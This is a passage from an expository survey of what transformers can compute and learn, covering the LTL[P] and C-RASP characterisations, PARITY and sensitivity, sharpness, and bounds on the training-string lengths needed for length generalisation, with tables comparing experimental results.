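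Wording strongly affected these scores. The study presented each problem in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms, and reported each model's score in its best format. Small models were almost perfect on constants in one format and close to chance in another. A low score in a single format is therefore weak evidence of what a pretrained model can track.

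### What intermediate tokens change

*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) shows how much the single-pass restriction matters by comparing models that write out their working with models that answer immediately. The models were four-layer transformers with about a million parameters. Every input was a balanced string of 32 bracket pairs, using four types of bracket. One task was to output the opening brackets on the path to the most deeply nested pair. The other was to output the opening brackets of the largest group of neighbouring pairs with nothing inside them.

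Valle and Reid trained some models to give the answer immediately and others to first write a trace that repeatedly copied the string with some brackets removed, until only the answer remained. In a third version, dots replaced the contents of the trace. They tested the models on nesting depths or group sizes that were not used in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 10 seeds.

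| Task | Values kept for testing | Answer only | With trace | With dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest path | middle | 80.5% | 98.0% | 4.3% |
| Deepest path | high | 50.9% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Deepest path | low | 39.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| Largest group | middle | 85.8% | 97.1% | 29.1% |
| Largest group | high | 23.9% | 62.2% | 0.0% |
| Largest group | low | 43.9% | 41.0% | 11.3% |

The trace usually helped, but not with low values, which need longer traces than any in the models' training data. For these values, the models had to generalise to new trace lengths.

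The models performed much worse with the dots than when they answered immediately. Padding can in theory make a transformer more powerful, but these models did not learn to use it. Since both tasks require an output string, the results do not directly show which languages the models could recognise.

StateBench also tests four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to generate the final state instead of choosing it from a list. The study calls them reasoning models, so they may have produced intermediate tokens, and their scores are not evidence about what a transformer can do in a single pass. All four did well on constants and overwriting. On modular addition and swaps, their accuracy fell as the inputs grew, reaching chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

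## Why theorems and trained models agree or disagree

Li and Cotterell's transformers had a run with perfect accuracy on each of the five LTL[P] languages and on none of the other seven. These results match their theorem but support it less strongly than they appear to, because the proof that fixed-precision transformers cannot recognise the other seven relies on attention weights rounding to zero, and no weight had to do so at the lengths tested.

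### The length in the theorem and the length in the tests

In 32-bit arithmetic, the formula for the maximum attention span gives about 7 × 10⁴⁴ positions, but the longest test strings had 500 symbols. A head that attends equally to 500 positions gives each a weight of 0.002, which a 32-bit format stores to about seven significant digits.

Li and Cotterell note this and treat it as further support, because the models showed no extra power even under favourable conditions. It also means that vanishing weights cannot have caused the failures. Any language becomes finite if we keep only its strings of up to 500 symbols, and LTL[P] can define every finite language. So for each of the seven languages, some fixed-precision transformer classifies every test string correctly.

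That transformer might have to be much larger than theirs, but a small one is enough for several of the languages. The two-layer model for (ab)∗ described earlier works at these lengths whatever the order of addition, and a similar model recognises aⁿbⁿ.

"Ends with b" takes more work, because the model has no position encoding to tell it which symbol came last. Three layers can do it:

1. A head in the first layer detects whether a position has anything before it, which identifies position 1.
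2. A head in the second layer attends equally to all earlier positions and has the value 1 at position 1 only. Its output at position m is 1/(m − 1), which gets smaller from left to right.
3. A head in the third layer gives position m the score −1,000,000/(m − 1), and gives position 1 an even lower score. The last symbol then has the highest score.

At the end of a 500-symbol string, the last symbol's score is about 4 higher than the previous symbol's and about 8 higher than that of the one before, so the last symbol gets about 98% of the weight. This construction is a deduction, not taken from the paper. It ignores layer normalisation and assumes that the softmax subtracts the largest score first, as practical implementations do.

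Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that models trained on 40 symbols and tested on 500 have enough depth, width and precision for the task, so their failures must come from how they learn.

One possible reason LTL[P] sorted the languages so well is the size of the weights they require. To recognise "contains a", a head can score every a higher than the other symbols. A lead of 10 gives a lone a among 500 symbols about 98% of the attention, and this lead only has to grow as the logarithm of the length. In the last-symbol head, the factor of 1,000,000 has to grow as the square of the length. Training usually starts from small weights, so it has much further to go to reach the last-symbol solution. This is a conjecture, since a solution with smaller weights may exist. It also does not explain the failure on aⁿbⁿ, where equal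 attention is enough.

### How far one symbol can move the output

In 2020 Michael Hahn gave a reason for failure that does not depend on rounding. If every attention score lies between −B and B, no position among n can have a weight above e²ᴮ/n, which is 1.5% when B = 1 and n = 500. Changing one symbol can therefore move the attention output at other positions only slightly, and later steps multiply that change by at most a constant. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) restates the result for transformers without layer normalisation, showing that changing one of n bits changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n.

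PARITY is a problem for these transformers because changing any single bit reverses the answer. As strings get longer, the outputs for accepted and rejected strings must get closer together.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts Hahn's proof that transformers with unique hard attention cannot recognise PARITY. The proof uses random restriction, which fixes some of the input symbols so that the heads attend mostly to those. The output then depends on only a few of the remaining symbols, whereas the answer to PARITY depends on all of them.

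The bound for soft attention overestimates the difficulty of other languages. It suggests that "starts with 1" should be hard, since the answer depends on one symbol, but transformers learn it easily. Chiang and Cholak showed that either layer normalisation or multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length removes the limit. Many expressivity results instead underestimate difficulty. For example, several formal models of soft attention have simple solutions for PARITY, but transformers struggle to learn it.

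### Solutions that a small change destroys

Hahn and Rofin instead studied the parameter settings around a solution. They used average sensitivity, the number of positions where flipping the bit would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. It is n for PARITY, grows in proportion to √n for "more 1s than 0s", and is 1 for "starts with 1".

To compute a highly sensitive function, a transformer has to magnify tiny differences. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides by the standard deviation of a vector's coordinates. If the standard deviation is 0.001, this multiplies differences by 1,000. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer computing PARITY needs either large parameters or strong magnification, and that this requirement grows with string length.

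Strong magnification is fragile, because a small change to the parameters can spread the coordinates apart and remove it. Sharpness measures this fragility as the average squared change in the output when all the parameters are shifted by a tiny amount in a random direction. If the outputs are 1 and −1 and the width is more than 12 times the number of layers, sharpness on long enough inputs is at least about the average sensitivity divided by n. For PARITY this bound is close to 1, however tiny the shift. For functions whose sensitivity grows more slowly than n, the bound tends to zero and predicts no difficulty.

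In experiments with transformers trained on fixed input lengths from 4 to 30, sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. For three less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. During training on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero, which fits the idea that training has to find a very narrow region. When the model wrote out the running parity after each bit, sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits, because each step then depends on only a few symbols.

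*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on this work, arguing that functions like PARITY require larger parameters and a feedforward network that approximates a rapidly oscillating function, which makes the loss more sharply curved.

Sensitivity explains the failure on PARITY well, but not most of the other failures. "Ends with b" has an average sensitivity of 1, the same as "starts with b", which Li and Cotterell's transformers learned perfectly. The average sensitivity of (ab)∗ is almost zero, because it contains only one of the roughly 1.1 trillion strings of 40 a's and b's. The theorem also applies to transformers without a mask, and describes the region around a solution rather than the path that training takes.

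### Programs that carry over to longer strings

Another explanation is that training favours simple algorithms that work at every length, when such algorithms exist. Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that short programs in a restricted language can solve. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this conjecture for an idealised learner. It uses C-RASP, the language for counting earlier positions and comparing the counts, to describe many of the tasks the theorem covers.

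For each context length n, the learner considers the transformers that match the target on every string of up to n/2 symbols and chooses one whose complexity penalty is close to the minimum among them. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the parameters, and how strongly the position encodings connect distant positions.

If a C-RASP program defines the target, the program translates into one solution that works at every length, so the learner never needs a solution with a higher penalty. Only finitely many algorithms have a penalty that low. Each incorrect one makes a mistake on some string, and the learner discards it once n/2 reaches the length of that string. Once n is large enough, only correct algorithms remain, and the learner's transformers are correct up to length n.

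The proof does not show how large n must be. It also assumes that the learner is given every short string and fits them all, and that the model multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input length.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on 17 of the regular languages that Bhattamishra and colleagues had used, training transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages, allowing the programs to test a position's remainder after division by a fixed number and whether two positions are a fixed distance apart. They proved that no such program exists for the other four. Transformers with learned position encodings generalised only on the 13 languages that have programs. Transformers without position encodings also generalised on the languages that have a program needing no information about positions.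 The researchers chose training settings using results on strings of up to 100 symbols, so only the results on strings of 101 to 150 symbols come from lengths that played no part in that choice.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an algorithm that decides whether a regular language is in C-RASP. It runs in polynomial time in the size of the language's syntactic monoid. They also found that generalisation differed sharply between two languages that look almost the same, one consisting of any sequence of the blocks ab and bbaa, and the other of any sequence of the blocks ab and aabb.

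Counting can explain the difference. Call the number of a's minus the number of b's so far the level. In a string built from the blocks ab and bbaa, the level is −1 both after the first b of bbaa, when another b must follow, and after bba, when an a must follow. A program can distinguish the two cases by comparing the number of b's that brought the level to −1 with the number that brought it to −2. The first number is one higher after the first b of bbaa, and the two are equal after bba.

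In strings built from the blocks ab and aabb, the level is 1 both after a, when either symbol can follow, and after aab, when only b can. In both cases, the string so far has as many steps up to level 2 as steps back down from it, so comparing these counts does not distinguish the two cases. This argument is a deduction, not the paper's proof.

### Two predictions for aⁿbⁿ

C-RASP and LTL[P] disagree about several of the languages that Li and Cotterell tested:

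| Language | In LTL[P]? | In C-RASP? | Perfect run in Li and Cotterell's tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five LTL[P] languages | yes | yes | yes |
| aⁿbⁿ | no | yes | no |
| (ab)∗ | no | yes | no |
| Balanced brackets, depth at most 2 | no | yes | no |
| PARITY | no | no | no |

LTL[P] predicts the result correctly in every row, while C-RASP is wrong in three rows. However, the transformers in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments generalised on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which favours C-RASP over LTL[P].

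The theorems do not conflict, because they describe different models. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues distinguish a transformer that rounds to fixed precision everywhere, which recognises the languages definable in LTL[P], from one whose precision inside attention grows with the input, which recognises those definable in C-RASP. On 500 symbols, a 32-bit transformer behaves much more like the second model, because its attention sums are almost exact. C-RASP should therefore describe these experiments better, which makes the failures on aⁿbⁿ, (ab)∗ and the brackets more puzzling.

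The experiments that support C-RASP differ from Li and Cotterell's in several ways:

| | Li and Cotterell | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | accept or reject the whole string | predict the set of possible next symbols at every position |
| Feedback from a 40-symbol string | one label | a target at each position |
| Non-members in training | yes, many of them near misses | none |
| Start-of-string symbol | no | yes |
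| Longest test relative to training | 12.5 times | 3 times |
| Success | no errors in at least one run | share of strings with every prediction correct |

Training feedback at every position may matter a great deal for counting. In aⁿbⁿ, a model that predicts next symbols has to find the point where the counts become equal, whereas a recogniser has to work out from a single label that the counts matter at all. The start-of-string symbol also helps, because equal attention gives it a weight of 1/n at position n. The model can use this weight to compare a count with a constant, as it must for brackets of limited depth.

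Position encodings cannot explain the disagreement over aⁿbⁿ, because transformers without encodings produced both the successes and the failures. Encodings do affect other comparisons. Huang and colleagues placed each training string at a random offset in the context window, so that the model also learned to use the encodings for later positions. This may explain why their models generalised on many languages where earlier models with encodings had not.

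Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so we cannot tell which matters most. Until someone does, the result on aⁿbⁿ is stronger evidence about the training method than about the architecture.

### Flip-flop errors

The flip-flop strings of Bingbin Liu and colleagues, described earlier, require a model to recall the most recently written bit. We can model this task as recognising the strings over {a, b, c} whose last symbol other than c is b. Huang and colleagues proved that C-RASP cannot define this language, even with remainders and fixed distances. Looking back a fixed distance does not help, because any number of c's can follow the last a or b. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses this result to explain the errors that Liu and colleagues observed.

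A softmax head can still solve the task up to a chosen length. We can take the last-symbol head from earlier and give every c a much lower score, so that the most recent a or b gets most of the weight.

This head's failures also show how errors can persist while accuracy stays high. At about 1,200 symbols, the most recent a or b gets only about half the attention weight if the string has few c's. On slightly longer strings, the head gives the wrong answer only when nearly all the other recent a's and b's differ from the last one. Random test strings seldom have this pattern, so a modest test could miss the errors. Trained models may not use this head, and the errors Liu and colleagues found may have other causes.

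### How long the training strings must be

Short training strings may cause the failures, and *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) shows what length is enough for small C-RASP programs. The paper's learner chooses the simplest program that fits every string up to some length. For one-layer programs whose constants are at most T, a length proportional to T² is enough. For a restricted class of two-layer programs with K heads, the sufficient length is T raised to a power proportional to K.

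Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no computable formula can give such a length for all two-layer C-RASP programs. Their proof uses the fact that these programs can encode multiplication. Consider strings of this form, where capitals are separate symbols:

xⁿ (zⁿ y Zⁿ Y)ᵐ

With n = 3 and m = 2, the string is xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y. It has 3 x's, 2 y's and 6 z's, so the counts satisfy x · y = z. A program can check the size of every block by comparing counts at each y and Y. Joining strings of this kind lets a program accept exactly the encoded whole-number solutions of any polynomial equation.

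The required training length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. If we could compute a sufficient length from the size, we could check every string up to that length to find out whether the program accepts any string, and so whether its equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved, in answer to David Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can do that for every equation.

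For transformers that round to fixed precision everywhere, there is a bound on the length of the strings a learner needs, but it is exponential in the size of the transformer. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can recognise the strings with at least 2ᵖ a's. It rejects all shorter strings, so a learner needs at least one string of length 2ᵖ or more to distinguish it from a transformer that rejects everything.

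Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that such lengths are one reason training fails. This is possible for complicated tasks, but aⁿbⁿ and (ab)∗ have very short programs, so these worst-case results don't explain why training fails on those two languages.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* considers both the length and number of training strings. If two fixed-precision transformers agree on every string up to a computable length C, they agree on all strings. The proof combines them into one partially ordered automaton that moves to a permanent "disagree" state when their outputs differ. If C is at least the number of state changes on the automaton's longest path, strings of length C can reach every state that longer strings can.

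In the worst case, C must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers and to the number of values the number format can represent, which is about 4.3 billion for 32-bit numbers. Yet Li and Cotterell's models learned the LTL[P] languages from strings of at most 40 symbols, far less than the guarantee requires.

The paper's trade-off between length and number of strings may be more useful in practice. Suppose C is 15 and the alphabet has two symbols. In the least favourable case, each new symbol has an even chance of moving the automaton to its next state. A random string of 15 symbols then has a 1 in 32,768 chance of reaching the end, and one of 30 symbols has a 57% chance. By the paper's bound, doubling the length reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 19,000. Increasing the length beyond 30 symbols brings little further benefit.

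*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that the uncomputable bound seems at odds with how quickly transformers often generalise in practice. To avoid that bound, the paper writes strings in a compressed form that replaces repeated parts with exponents, and obtains a polynomial bound on the compressed length. A very long string can therefore count as short if it is repetitive enough.

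All of these learners find a perfect fit to the training data by definition. None of the bounds describes what gradient descent finds.

### Three claims about failure

When a transformer fails on a language, we can make three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No weights exist | a proof that covers every setting of the parameters | PARITY at all lengths, in the LTL[P] model |
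| Weights exist, but training misses them | explicit weights and failed training runs | (ab)∗ up to 500 symbols |
| Weights work only up to some length | explicit weights and the length at which they fail | looking back a fixed distance with conventional RoPE, as Jerad and colleagues showed |

All three can be true of the same language. In the LTL[P] model, no weights recognise "ends with b" at every length. The last-symbol head recognises it at every length up to 500, but the same weights stop working beyond about 1,200 symbols. Training did not find a solution even for lengths up to 500.

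Training can also fail to find weights that exist for every length, as with the constants in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*.

These distinctions limit what we can conclude about a deployed model from each kind of theorem. An upper bound such as LTL[P] guarantees that, for any language outside LTL[P], a model meeting the theorem's assumptions makes a mistake on some string, but perhaps only on one far longer than its context window. If the softmax runs in half precision and the hardware replaces subnormal numbers with zero, the maximum attention span is 16,384 positions, which is well within many context windows, so vanishing attention weights could cause errors in practice. But most deployed models use position encodings and let positions attend to themselves, so we cannot apply the theorem to them directly.

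A construction shows that the architecture can do a task, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular trained model has learned it. If a trained model fails at the task, the cause must be something other than the architecture's limits, and different data, more feedback or intermediate tokens might help.

A theorem about length generalisation, such as Huang and colleagues', gives a reason to expect a model trained on long enough strings to succeed on longer ones. Without a bound on the training length required, the theorem cannot guarantee this for a model trained on strings of any particular length, such as 40 symbols. Results about sharp minima suggest that a model that computes PARITY correctly on the strings tested may fail on longer ones if its parameters are even slightly off.

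### Why results about unlimited length are still useful

Strobl and colleagues study strings of unlimited length for reasons that concern what a transformer can express. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues add a reason based on learning. They consider an ideal learner that sees every string up to a chosen length and fits all of them perfectly. If even this learner needs very long strings, gradient descent on a limited sample should need them too. The argument supports only negative results, because a real learner may fail where the ideal one succeeds.

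Results about unlimited length also show which resource runs out as inputs grow. Making the strings ten times longer requires the factor in the last-symbol head to be 100 times larger, while the head for "contains a" only has to increase its lead from 10 to about 12.3. Both heads work on 500 symbols, so testing only at that length would not reveal the difference.
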